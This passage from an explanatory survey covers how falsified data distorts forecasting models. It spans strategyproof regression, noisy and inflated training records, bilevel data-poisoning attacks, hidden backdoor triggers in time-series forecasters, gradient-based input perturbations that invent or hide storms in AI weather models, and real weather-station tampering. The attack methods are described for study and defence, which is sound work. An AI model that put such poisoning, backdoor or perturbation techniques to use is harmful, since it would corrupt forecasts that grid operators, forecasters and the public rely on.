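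A larger study by some of the same researchers, *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004), covered more than 3,000 orders that one buyer placed with 78 suppliers over two years. Suppliers that had experienced more cancellations delivered later, and the buyer cancelled more of its soft orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as each side punishing the other for past behaviour. The data are observational, so there could be another explanation, such as an unstable product line causing both the late deliveries and the cancellations.

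If the interpretation is right, discounting has a drawback that the one-off model leaves out. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a lower weight always reduces the incentive to inflate. In this supply chain, a supplier that discounts forecasts delivers late, and the buyer responds by inflating more. The effects differ because the chip manufacturer wants a machine by a certain date and may inflate more to get the same result from a sceptical supplier. Suppose a supplier's program learned the 30% cancellation rate and multiplied every forecast by 0.7. A buyer that knew this and wanted the supplier to prepare 100 machines would forecast 143.

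*Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that a long-run relationship can sustain honest forecasting, because each side can check the other's record and punish false reports. Honest forecasting is more likely in a stable industry, where both firms value the relationship and over-forecasting is easy to detect. It is harder to detect in the chip industry, where demand swings widely and a buyer can blame a cancellation on the market.

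Discounting a forecast can turn out well for reasons nobody could have checked at the time. Cohen and colleagues recount that Boeing's suppliers did not trust its forecast of strong growth in 1997 and could not fill its large orders for parts, which held up production of the 747. Their caution looked wise a year later, after the Asian financial crisis, but one good outcome can't show that they gave the forecast the right weight.

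### Fitting rules that remove the reason to lie

Some researchers have tried to design forecasting models that give sources no reason to exaggerate. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) motivate their paper, *Incentive compatible regression learning*, with the example of the clothing chain Zara, which used regression to predict each week's demand from past sales and store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended largely on sales in their own shops, and researchers who worked on the system believed that managers often requested more than they needed, especially when a popular item was scarce.

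A source can gain by exaggerating when a model uses ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a model must give a single forecast for two sources whose true values are 2 and 0. If both report honestly, it forecasts the average, 1. If the first source reports 4 instead of 2, the forecast becomes 2, which is what that source wanted.

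Minimising the sum of absolute errors removes the incentive to exaggerate. For a single forecast, this means using the median. Suppose three shops need 100, 120 and 160 shirts, and headquarters sends every shop the same number. The median is 120. If the third shop asks for 300, the median is still 120, whereas the average would jump from 127 to 173. The third shop could move the median only by asking for fewer than 120, which would take the forecast further from what it needs. A rule under which no single source can gain by lying is called strategyproof. Dekel and colleagues proved that minimising absolute errors is also strategyproof for regression, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. Even a group of sources can't lie in a way that benefits one member without making another worse off.

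*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to forecasters who give sources different weights, provided the weights do not depend on the reported values, and who add the usual penalties against overfitting. The paper also develops another family of rules. With one input variable, such a rule might divide the points into a left and a right group and choose the line that has as many points above it as below in each group. If a source exaggerates a value that was already above the line, the point stays above it and the line doesn't move.

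This protection reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues proved that, for some sets of inputs, no strategyproof rule can guarantee a squared error below twice that of least squares. For the absolute-error rule, they guarantee only that the squared error is at most n times the least-squares error, where n is the number of data points. Both results describe worst cases on the data used for fitting. They left open how much accuracy such rules lose on data drawn from an ordinary statistical distribution. A company whose sources inflate heavily could well forecast better with a strategyproof rule, since least squares would closely fit the false reports.

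The guarantee also doesn't hold for every quantile. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a source gains by misreporting its data to a regression that estimates the 0.4 quantile. Replacing least squares with median regression therefore doesn't necessarily protect the ends of a forecaster's prediction intervals.

A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes each source wants the forecast at its own point to be as close as possible to its true value. A shop that needs 120 shirts but would be happy to receive 160 violates this assumption. If it asks for 160 in the example above, the median rises from 120 to 160. The median protects against shops that exaggerate to correct a forecast they consider too low, but not against shops that simply want more. Zara's managers may have simply wanted more, since they were paid largely on sales.

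Sources must also control only one data point each, but a distributor that reports every day supplies hundreds. Dekel and colleagues show that minimising absolute error is no longer strategyproof when a source controls several points. They propose charging each source according to the losses the fitted model causes the others, which aligns its interests with the group's. With enough data, a source's maximum expected gain from lying becomes arbitrarily small, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Without payments, they found an approximately strategyproof rule only for very simple models, and its total error can be up to three times the minimum.

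## What false training data does to a fitted model

Most forecasting models have no rule that discourages sources from lying. False records can leave such a model accurate, make it respond too weakly to its inputs, or make it badly wrong. The effect depends on whether the errors are random, whether they affect the inputs or the target (the quantity the model learns to predict), and whether they continue after the model is fitted.

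### Random errors in an input

Suppose electricity demand rises by 4 megawatts for each degree the temperature rises, and a company estimates this slope from past demand and the readings of one thermometer. The true temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The thermometer's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and are unrelated to the true temperature.

Least squares divides the covariance of readings and demand by the variance of the readings. The errors have nothing to do with demand, so the covariance is what it would be with a perfect thermometer, 4 × 25 = 100. But the readings vary more than the temperature does, because the variance of the errors adds to that of the temperature. The slope therefore comes out too small:

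fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error)) = 4 × 25 / (25 + 25) = 2

In the records, days with a thermometer reading 10 degrees above average were on average only 5 degrees warmer than usual, so their demand was only 20 megawatts above normal. The fitted model therefore estimates that demand rises by 2 megawatts per degree of reading, half the actual rise of 4 megawatts per degree of warming. Statisticians call this shrinking attenuation. The fraction, here one half, is the same as the weight Bayes' rule would give the doubtful readings, although nobody told the model how reliable the thermometer was.

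As long as the thermometer stays this poor, the halved slope gives the best forecasts, with a mean squared error of 200. Using the true slope of 4 would give an error of 400, which is no better than ignoring the thermometer altogether. Fitting the model produces the halved slope without any special method.

The caution becomes excessive when the company installs an accurate thermometer and keeps the old model. On a day 10 degrees warmer than average, demand will be 40 megawatts above normal, but the model still adds only 20. The mean squared error falls to 100 because the input has improved, though a refitted model would make almost no error. Since the forecasts have become more accurate, the company may not notice that they could be much better.

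Errors that attenuate the coefficient on one input can also raise the coefficient on another. Suppose the company adds an accurate thermometer in a nearby town. The temperature there varies as much as the local temperature and has a correlation of 0.8 with it, but has no effect of its own on demand. The fitted slopes are then about 1.1 for the inaccurate local thermometer and 2.4 for the accurate one. The model has shifted weight to the more reliable input, much as Frankel and Kartik recommend for data that is hard to manipulate, but it can do so only because the training data already contained the errors.

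### Steady inflation that stops

Suppose next that a distributor always overstates demand by 20%, reporting 120 megawatts when demand will be 100. The company measures actual demand with its own accurate meters and fits a model to predict it from the distributor's reports. As with the meter that always ran 10% high, fitting corrects the error, here by multiplying each report by 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the distributor had instead added a fixed 20 megawatts, the model's constant term would have corrected the error by subtracting 20.

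Suppose a distributor inflated every report in the training data by 20%, and an audit then leads it to report honestly. It reports 100 for a demand of 100, but the model still corrects for the inflation and forecasts 83, about 17% too low. If the distributor had instead raised its inflation to 40%, the forecasts would have been about 17% too high.

Refitting corrects this only slowly. Suppose the company refits every month on the previous two years of data. A year after the audit, half the records are still inflated, and a model that multiplies every report by a single factor will use about 0.90, so its forecasts will be about 10% too low. An extra input that marks which reports came before the audit would solve the problem at once, but someone has to know when the distributor changed its behaviour.

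### Inflated targets

Inflated targets cause errors straight away. If the company has no meters of its own and trains its model on the distributor's inflated demand records, the model learns to forecast 120 when demand will be 100. Accurate inputs, such as good weather data, do not correct the error. The usual test on held-back records does not reveal it, because those records are inflated too. A forecast of 120 matches the recorded 120, so the model appears to be perfect.

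Many models predict a series from its own past values, so the inflation affects inputs and targets together. Suppose a factory's load averages 500 kilowatts, and a model fitted to honest readings would be:

forecast = 100 + 0.8 × last hour's load

If every reading in the training data is 20% too high, the weight stays at 0.8 and the constant becomes 120. Once the readings are accurate, the forecast for the hour after a normal load of 500 is 520, only 4% too high, because it depends mostly on the latest reading. The error grows in longer forecasts because they move toward the inflated average of 600. The forecast for ten hours ahead is 589.

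Random errors in a target do much less harm because overstatements and understatements roughly cancel in the fitted line. Their main effect is to widen the prediction interval.

In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2018) tested how inflated training data affects electricity forecasts. They multiplied randomly chosen values in a real load history by random factors, then forecast a year ahead using linear regression, support vector regression, a neural network and a fuzzy regression, which estimates ranges instead of single coefficients. Support vector regression was the most robust, followed closely by linear regression, and the fuzzy regression was the least robust. None of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the attacks were large.

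Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) used the same competition data in a follow-up, *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, which shows how the errors grow. They trained models on hourly loads from 2005 and 2006 and tested them on unaltered loads from 2007. The inputs were temperature, the calendar and a time trend, so the false loads entered only as targets. The increases in the attacked hours varied, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. The table gives the average percentage error of two of the models. Its third column is the share of hours attacked multiplied by the average increase, which is how far least squares should overshoot.

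| Hours attacked | Average increase | Expected overshoot | Linear regression | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 17.4% | 6.9% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 27.4% | 12.9% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 37.2% | 28.7% |

The errors of linear regression are close to those calculated by simple multiplication. The model has learned the average of the false records, with no sign that it discounts them. Support vector regression penalises large errors in proportion to their size rather than their square, so it behaves more like a median and resists false values as long as most records are genuine. It outperforms linear regression by much more here than the 2018 ranking suggests, but most of that advantage disappears when 80% of the hours are false.

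The follow-up also shows how much the direction of the data errors matters. When Luo and colleagues changed the values for 70% of the hours by anything from −90% to +90%, linear regression's error rose only from 5.2% to 6.9%. When they changed the same share by 0% to +180%, it rose to 60.1%. The changes were equally scattered in both tests, but in the first the increases and decreases cancelled out.

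### Why a few records can move the whole line

Those attacks falsified hours chosen at random. Someone who can choose which records to falsify needs far fewer, because some records affect a fitted line much more than others.

Suppose a company has records for eleven days, one at each whole degree from 15 to 25. Demand was 100 megawatts at 20 degrees and rose by exactly 4 megawatts per degree. If someone adds 33 megawatts to the record for the 20-degree day, the slope of the fitted line does not change and every forecast rises by 3 megawatts. If they add the 33 megawatts to the 25-degree day instead, the slope rises from 4 to 5.5. The forecast is then 10.5 megawatts too high for a 25-degree day and 4.5 megawatts too low for a 15-degree day.

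The slope changes by the false addition times the record's distance from the average input, divided by the sum of all records' squared distances, which here is 33 × 5 / 110 = 1.5. Statisticians call this influence of records with unusual inputs leverage.

Leverage can also make a model stop responding to a useful input. If someone adds an invented twelfth day to the honest records, with a temperature of 40 degrees and demand of 76 megawatts, the fitted slope falls to exactly zero and the model forecasts 98 megawatts at every temperature. A check for impossible temperatures might catch that record. But an invented day at 25 degrees with demand of 80 megawatts, both within the range of the honest data, still cuts the slope from 4 to 2.6. The resulting forecasts would look like those of a model fitted to unreliable temperature readings.

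### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Someone who poisons training data to do as much damage as possible has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another, because the damage depends on the model that the forecaster will fit:

choose P to maximise E(θ(P)), where θ(P) minimises L(D + P, θ)

Here D is the set of honest records, P the set of false ones, and θ the model's coefficients. L is the error the forecaster minimises when fitting the model, and E is the fitted model's error on honest data. The poisoner guesses a set of false records, works out which model the forecaster would fit to all the data, measures that model's error on honest data, and adjusts the false records to increase it.

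*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of attacks that poison the training data of linear regression models. It used 1,400 records from each of three data sets, which covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. False records made up between 4% and 20% of the training data, and every value had to stay within the range of the genuine data. In the worst case, the false records multiplied the model's mean squared error by 155.7, which made its typical error about 12 times as large.

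When 20% of the records were false, the warfarin dose predicted by one type of regression changed by at least 139% for half of the patients. When 8% were false, it still changed by about 75% for half of them. No real patient received these doses, but the fitting procedure would have given no warning to a doctor who relied on such a model.

Choosing the false target values together with the inputs made the attacks stronger, producing up to 6.83 times the mean squared error of an attack adapted from earlier work on classification. The attacker also didn't need the real training data. On the health and loan data, false records prepared with a substitute data set produced 93% to 130% of the error of those prepared with the real one. The attacks did less damage to the loan model, possibly because a straight line fitted the loan data poorly to begin with.

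Later researchers have mostly made the attacks stronger or harder to spot. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, caused larger errors with the same share of false records by choosing each one based on those already added. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, showed that less conspicuous false points can damage neural networks as well as linear models, and that robust fitting methods often did worse than no defence against these attacks. Less conspicuous points each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider that realistic, because a company often buys many sensors of the same type, and someone who can compromise one can usually compromise the rest with little extra effort.

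An attacker may not need to invent records. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) describes an attack that keeps the real records and changes only their target values, up to a fixed limit. The damage carried over to test data the attacker had not used. Inflated sales figures would fit this description better than invented customers.

Other recent work studies attacks on more kinds of data and model. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) covers inputs that are categories, such as the purpose of a loan. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) covers a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes and searches for the most damaging attack overall. Most earlier attacks refine the false records step by step and may stop short of the worst case, so the worst possible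 damage may be greater than the damage they cause.

Poisoning can also spread between forecasters. In federated learning, each building trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the weights to a server, which averages them. In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (2026), Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues trained some buildings' copies on altered histories. This raised the forecasting error across all buildings by up to 131%, although the other buildings' data was unaltered. Alterations from a neural network trained to cause large errors did more harm than random noise with the same maximum size.

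### Backdoors

Some attackers use false training data to teach a model a hidden response, called a backdoor, while keeping its forecasts accurate nearly all the time. The model gives a forecast that the attacker chose in advance only when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input.

Someone might alter a public data set of electricity loads so that a small zigzag in one meter's readings always comes just before a fall in demand. A flexible model trained on the data learns this association as it would a real one. Months later, anyone who can put the same zigzag into the live readings can make the model forecast a fall.

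*BACKTIME* (2024) introduced backdoors for models that forecast several series at once. It treats the attack as another two-level problem, in which the attacker designs the trigger while anticipating how the forecaster will train, and tries to change little of the data. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes the likely setting, in which a company trains a private model on outside data. The attacker can change that data but does not know which type of model the company will use.

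BACKTIME's attack affected forecasts up to 12 steps ahead, while the later *BadTime* (2025) reports one that works up to 720 steps ahead, or 30 days of hourly data. *Mind the Intention* (2026) considers backdoors designed to disrupt the operation of a local power network, not just to make the forecast wrong. Such an attacker would care most about the few hours when an error leads to a bad decision, and those hours may hardly affect the average error.

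The trigger can also be something that occurs without the attacker's help. Sievers and colleagues used certain hours of the day, so the attacker didn't have to alter the live readings. Errors in those hours rose by up to 48%, and the attack was hard to detect because it affected no other hours.

Ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. If the test data is clean, the trigger never appears and the model does well. In test data from the same poisoned source, the false pattern still follows the trigger, so the model again seems to be right. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition on a harder task, in which entrants had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in forecasting models for spacecraft data. The agency was concerned about models that engineers keep training on new data from a spacecraft, which gives an attacker repeated chances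 to insert a backdoor. Researchers have begun to propose defences, including *TimeGuard* (2026), which tries to keep poisoned samples out of training, and *The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026).

### Telling caution from distortion

A fitted model discounts unreliable inputs by the right amount only when their errors are random and stay as large as they were in training. Inflated targets, deliberately chosen false records and backdoors all distort its forecasts, because fitting treats the records as true. If an input was steadily inflated during training and the inflation then stops, the model still applies the correction it learned, which is now out of date and can be mistaken for caution about the new reports.

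A company can distinguish these last two cases with a few months of unmanipulated data. After attenuation, forecasts are too close to the average, so they are too low when demand is high and too high when demand is low. After absorbed inflation, they are too low at every level of demand. The company should increase the model's response to its input in the first case and scale up all its forecasts in the second.

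Poisoning is harder to recognise from forecasts alone. A slope of 2.6 where the truth is 4 makes forecasts vary too little, whether the cause is a noisy thermometer or one invented day. Refitting the model with a few records left out can help distinguish the two. A slope attenuated by noise hardly changes, because the noise is spread over all the records, but the slope in the eleven-day example returns to 4 once the invented day is removed. If the poisoner has spread the damage over hundreds of slightly false records, leaving out a few will change very little.

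## What falsified readings do to a trained numerical forecaster

Someone who can't access a model's training data may still be able to falsify the readings it receives once it is in use. The model's forecasts recover once the false readings drop out of its input history. Until then, the damage depends on how large the changes are and how well the falsifier knows the model.

### Finding the change that moves a forecast most

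Suppose a model forecasts a factory's load for the next hour from its last two hourly readings:

forecast = 100 + 1.2 × latest reading − 0.4 × previous reading

If the latest and previous readings are both 500 kilowatts, the forecast is 500. Suppose someone can alter each reading by up to 5 kilowatts without attracting attention. Adding 5 to the latest reading raises the forecast by 6 kilowatts, and adding 5 to the previous one lowers it by 2, so adding 5 to both raises it by only 4. Adding 5 to the latest reading and subtracting 5 from the previous one raises the forecast by 8, because the two readings now look like the start of an upward trend.

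The numbers 1.2 and −0.4 are the forecast's slopes, meaning how far it moves for each unit added to an input. The list of all the slopes is called the gradient. If no reading may change by more than ε, the forecast rises most when every reading changes by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

change to reading i = ε × sign(slope i)

rise in forecast = ε × (|slope 1| + |slope 2| + ...)

An attacker can shift a forecast much further when the model uses a long history of readings. Suppose a model uses 84 readings, of which 47 have a slope of 0.1 and 37 have a slope of −0.1. Adding 5 kilowatts to every reading raises the forecast by 5. Random errors of plus or minus 5 kilowatts typically move it by about 4.6, because most of their effects cancel. An attacker who uses the gradient to choose the sign of each 5-kilowatt change can move it by 42.

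The gradient of a neural network's forecast depends on the current inputs, so an attacker changes the inputs slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The attacker can calculate it with the same software that developers use to train the network. Someone without access to the model can train a substitute, find changes that work on it and hope they also work on the original.

These figures assume that the attacker can choose the whole history afresh for each forecast. This isn't possible with a live meter, because each reading stays in the history for several forecasts. In the two-reading model, raising a reading by 5 kilowatts adds 6 to the next forecast but subtracts 2 from the one after, so an attacker can't raise every forecast by 8. Adding 5 to every reading gives a steady rise of 4, and no other pattern gives a higher average. The attacker must also choose each change before knowing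 the later readings.

A company's own checks can further limit the attacker. An alarm did this in Anand and Pappas's attacks on a state-space forecaster, a network that condenses past readings into a running summary.

### Raising the error or steering the forecast

A saboteur may want the forecast to be as wrong as possible, in either direction, while someone with money at stake usually wants it to move in a particular direction, whether or not that makes it less accurate.

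If the honest forecast is 500 kilowatts and the load turns out to be 510, raising the forecast to 508 reduces its error from 10 to 2, while lowering it to 492 increases the error to 18. A saboteur who correctly guessed that the load would exceed 500 would therefore lower the forecast. A factory that earns money by using less than its forecast would raise it in this hour and all others.

Falsified readings can shift a model's forecasts while barely changing its typical error. If honest forecasts have a typical error of 20 kilowatts, equally often too high and too low, pushing all of them up by 8 raises the typical error only to about 21.5. An operator watching that figure might not notice, even though the factory gains 8 kilowatts every hour. Comparing each forecast with the same model's forecast from honest data would show the full 8.

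### Inventing and hiding storms

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, showed how far an attacker with full knowledge can steer GenCast, a large Google model that learned to forecast from past weather records instead of simulating the physics of the atmosphere. They describe it as more accurate than the best traditional system over the same range of days, for both everyday and extreme weather.

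GenCast represents the weather at one moment as more than five million values, such as temperatures, winds and pressures, on a grid of 65,160 points around the globe. It uses the two latest weather states to predict the state 12 hours later. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in 40 steps, guided by those two states. It then uses this forecast as an input to predict the next 12 hours. Different starting noise gives different forecasts, and a set of them, called an ensemble, shows the range of likely weather.

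This design makes the gradient hard to calculate. Tracing the effect of every input through all 40 steps takes too much computing power, and a change that works with one sample of starting noise may fail with another. Imgrund and colleagues therefore used a two-step version of the process, with one step at a high noise level and one at a low level, and drew new noise in each of 50 rounds of adjustment. When they instead used the simpler approximation from GenCast's training, the attack on rainfall forecasts was about a third as effective.

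For each variable, the changes had to average zero across the grid, which rules out simple inflation. Their standard deviation also had to stay below a small percentage of the background error, the normal difference between a short-range forecast and the weather state that forecasters later settle on.

They then picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres. For each, they chose a date in 2022 and altered the weather data from two days earlier to try to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain there. They counted a forecast as extreme if it departed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of yearly maximum departures.

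| Target | Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average rise in forecast with 0.25% added noise | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

A rise of 30.7 metres per second (111 kilometres per hour), sustained for 12 hours, is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Imgrund and colleagues summarise the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. In their experiments, however, the percentage is the amount of noise added across the grid, not the share of readings altered. They connect the two by reasoning that about 100 satellites supply data to a major forecasting centre, so an average satellite accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error. By that reasoning, someone who controls one satellite could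 add 0.25% noise.

The detection figures come from a statistical test for excess variance, applied to attacks just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the defender knows exactly how much the data normally varies, which no real defender does. Two older attack methods needed so much more noise that the test would detect them more than 95% of the time for wind and rain. But the test measures only the amount of noise, and the newer attack depends on how the noise is arranged. A check for physical consistency, such as whether the winds fit the pressures, might do better, because the attack did not have to preserve those relationships.

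The same method can hide real disasters. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of three past events, each of which GenCast would otherwise have forecast correctly. In the altered forecasts, Cyclone Amphan, which hit South Asia in 2020, released its rain over the ocean and weakened before landfall, and Hurricane Katrina's track moved away from New Orleans. The European heat wave of 2006 disappeared, but the attack overshot and produced temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea. A human forecaster would probably question temperatures that low in summer, but not a storm that weakens at sea, because that looks ordinary.

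In all of these cases, the forecast shifts far more than the evidence justifies. Changes to the readings that are far smaller than ordinary measurement error provide almost no evidence about the weather two days later, so they should barely affect the forecast.

### Could someone attack a working weather service?

The experiments leave out data assimilation, an important part of real forecasting. In this step, weather services combine raw readings with a recent short-range forecast before running the model, weighting each source by its expected error, much as the electricity company did with the distributor's report. Imgrund and colleagues altered the weather state that assimilation produces, but someone who controlled a satellite could alter only the readings that go into it. Assimilation might weaken carefully arranged changes or alter their pattern.

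The researchers reply that their limit on the noise was conservative, and that future systems may forecast directly from raw observations, which would let an attacker calculate the gradient for each reading. This answers part of the objection, but the experiments are still much stronger evidence of GenCast's sensitivity than of what one satellite operator could do today.

An attacker would also need the model's weights, which developers have published for many leading weather models. Without them, trial and error would be too slow. A model that issues one forecast every 12 hours would take 500 days to answer 1,000 queries, which is a low number for such attacks. Weather services also keep updating their forecasts, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying data until somebody acted on the false forecast.

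Imgrund and colleagues consider running a traditional physics-based model alongside the AI model an inadequate precaution. If forecasters consult the physics-based model only when the AI model predicts extreme weather, they will never check a forecast from which an attacker has removed a storm. Always running both models would solve that problem. Their other objection is harder to answer, because forecasters cannot tell from a disagreement which model is wrong, and AI models sometimes predict real extremes earlier than physical ones. They conclude that weather services should delay large-scale use of AI models unless they can fully trust the data.

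*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) is a white paper prepared for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs both kinds of model. Mahendran and colleagues write that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems and that they would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. They do see motives, since forecasts affect energy and commodity prices and climate projections affect the cost of insurance and property. Their recommendations include continuous monitoring for anomalies, training on adversarial examples, and hiring people to attack the system to find its weaknesses. These are their own views, not an official ECMWF position.

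An attacked forecast may also look wrong to an expert. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models* (Froelich and Engelke, 2026), presented at the European Geosciences Union's meeting in May 2026, reported attacks on Operational GraphCast, another AI weather model, at a finer resolution of a quarter of a degree. The attacks could control the forecast tracks of tropical cyclones, which supports the Katrina result. But the resulting storms lacked realistic changes in temperature, wind and pressure from place to place, even in a version of the model that other researchers had adjusted to represent fine detail better.

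A blurred cyclone is weak evidence of tampering, because AI weather models also tend to blur storms when the data is unaltered. Froelich and Engelke wanted to generate realistic storms for research, so they did not measure whether blurring could reveal an attack. A sudden increase in blurring might still be worth investigating.

### Tampering with real weather stations

Documented tampering with weather instruments has been far cruder, and it has come from people who stood to gain from the reading itself.

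In April 2026, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris twice jumped unexpectedly in the evening, by 4°C on April 6 and 5°C on April 15. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the April 15 reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity fell abruptly. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. The contracts for those two days attracted about $1.4 million.

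One trader staked $119 on April 15 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering. CNN's *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. When these reports appeared, the police had not established who was responsible or how they did it. Internet users speculated about a hairdryer or a lighter.

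The false reading was fairly easy to spot by checking other instruments. NPR cites an analysis that found no similar spike at any other station in the area. A forecaster that compared neighbouring stations should have given the reading almost no weight. One that received only this station's temperatures could have detected the problem only from the speed of the jump.

Two Colorado farmers were sentenced to prison for tampering with rain gauges to defraud crop insurance programmes that pay out when rainfall is unusually low. They also agreed to pay more than $6.5 million, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado.

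Neither scheme required any knowledge of a forecasting model, because the payment depended directly on the instrument's reading. The false readings can still harm forecasters, because anyone who uses an affected station as an input to a local forecast receives them too. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who helped report the Paris readings, told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers also use that station's data for take-offs and landings.

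### Large faults in the history

A tampered or broken instrument may produce large, obvious errors, so a good forecaster has a fair chance of discounting them. Zhao and colleagues tested whether 21 models do this, using six data sets on electricity, power equipment and weather. Each model forecast the next 96 readings from a history of 336, first with the history unaltered and then with a fault in it. The researchers used faults of five levels of severity and placed them in the parts of the history that mattered most for the forecast.

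The study used four kinds of fault, two temporary and two persistent. The temporary faults were a spike or brief drift with distorted timing, and a disturbance that made related series move at the wrong times or in the wrong directions. In the first persistent fault, the history appeared to enter a new regime, with a different trend, cycle and volatility, and many readings around the change were missing. In the second, a faulty sensor's error spread into the series that depended on it.

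The temporary faults raised the median squared error by at most 18% for any model, while the persistent faults often multiplied it by hundreds. The rule that repeats the last reading helps explain the difference. Its median error didn't rise under the temporary faults, so those faults usually didn't change the latest reading. Under the false regime change, its error rose by about 27,000%. The main difference may therefore be whether the fault was still present, and how large it was, when the forecast began.

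The table shows mean squared errors for some of the models, averaged over all four kinds of fault. Zhao and colleagues calculated the ratio of faulty to clean error for each data set and averaged the six ratios, so the last column is not the third column divided by the second.

| Model | Error with honest history | Error with faults | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (older neural network) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
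| N-BEATS (neural network) | 0.449 | 21.6 | 54.6 |
| iTransformer (newer neural network) | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Repeat the last reading | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| Moirai (pretrained) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| Chronos (pretrained) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |

The three pretrained time-series models had the worst ratios of all 21. On honest data, TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error, while Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th, so only TimesFM fully fits Zhao and colleagues' description of the three as top-tier. All three predate Chronos-2.

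A few extreme cases dominate the averages. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by median increase in error across all the tests, iTransformer came last, TimesFM 18th, Chronos 17th and Moirai 10th. But that ranking combines persistent faults with the temporary ones that hardly affected any model. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, the three pretrained models, had the largest median increases for each kind of persistent fault.

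When the history contained faults, the pretrained models had larger average errors than the rule that repeats the last reading. If their forecasts had returned to the earlier pattern, they should have beaten that rule easily. The forecasts seem to have followed the false pattern and sometimes extended it, though squared errors alone can't show the direction of each forecast. Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions about cycles and smoothness, which fail when a fault alters the series. Rescaling may also contribute, because a model that rescales each series by its own history, as Chronos-2 does, bases its normal level partly on the false readings.

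The LSTM's good result in this benchmark is weak evidence that it handles bad data well, because the real future always follows the unfalsified history and every apparent regime change is therefore false. A model that ignored all large shifts would get an excellent score, but it would fail badly the first time a factory really doubled its production. The LSTM may owe some of its result to such insensitivity, since its internal values have fixed limits that restrict how extreme its forecasts can be.

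Suppose a series of past readings ends 10 units above its usual level, and half of all such shifts are real. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error moves up by 5, with an interval wide enough to cover both possibilities. If none of the shifts are real, the forecast should not move. Tests that include only false shifts can't show whether a forecaster discounts only false shifts or discounts all shifts. A fairer test would include genuine regime changes in the same proportion as occur in use.

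### Random noise and sudden impulses

More recent pretrained models also have trouble with noisy histories. In *EIDOS*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) added two kinds of error to a standard set of 97 forecasting tasks: random noise with a standard deviation up to 0.8 times that of the series, and sudden impulses. Forecasts from Chronos-2 and Moirai2 got worse rapidly under both.

Zhou and colleagues developed a rival model, EIDOS, and measured each model's deterioration relative to its own score on clean data. Chronos-2 scored better than EIDOS on clean data, so it could deteriorate faster and still forecast better at moderate noise levels.

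Even a perfect forecaster would do worse with noisy data, because noise destroys information. A single reading with noise of 0.8 standard deviations should get 1 / (1 + 0.8²), or about 61%, of the weight given to an exact reading. To separate rational caution from corrupted updating, the tests would need to compare each model with the best possible forecast from the noisy history.

### Do the models revert, widen or extrapolate?

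A pretrained model given a bad history could fall back towards the series' average, widen its prediction interval, or carry the error into its forecast. The evidence for each response differs.

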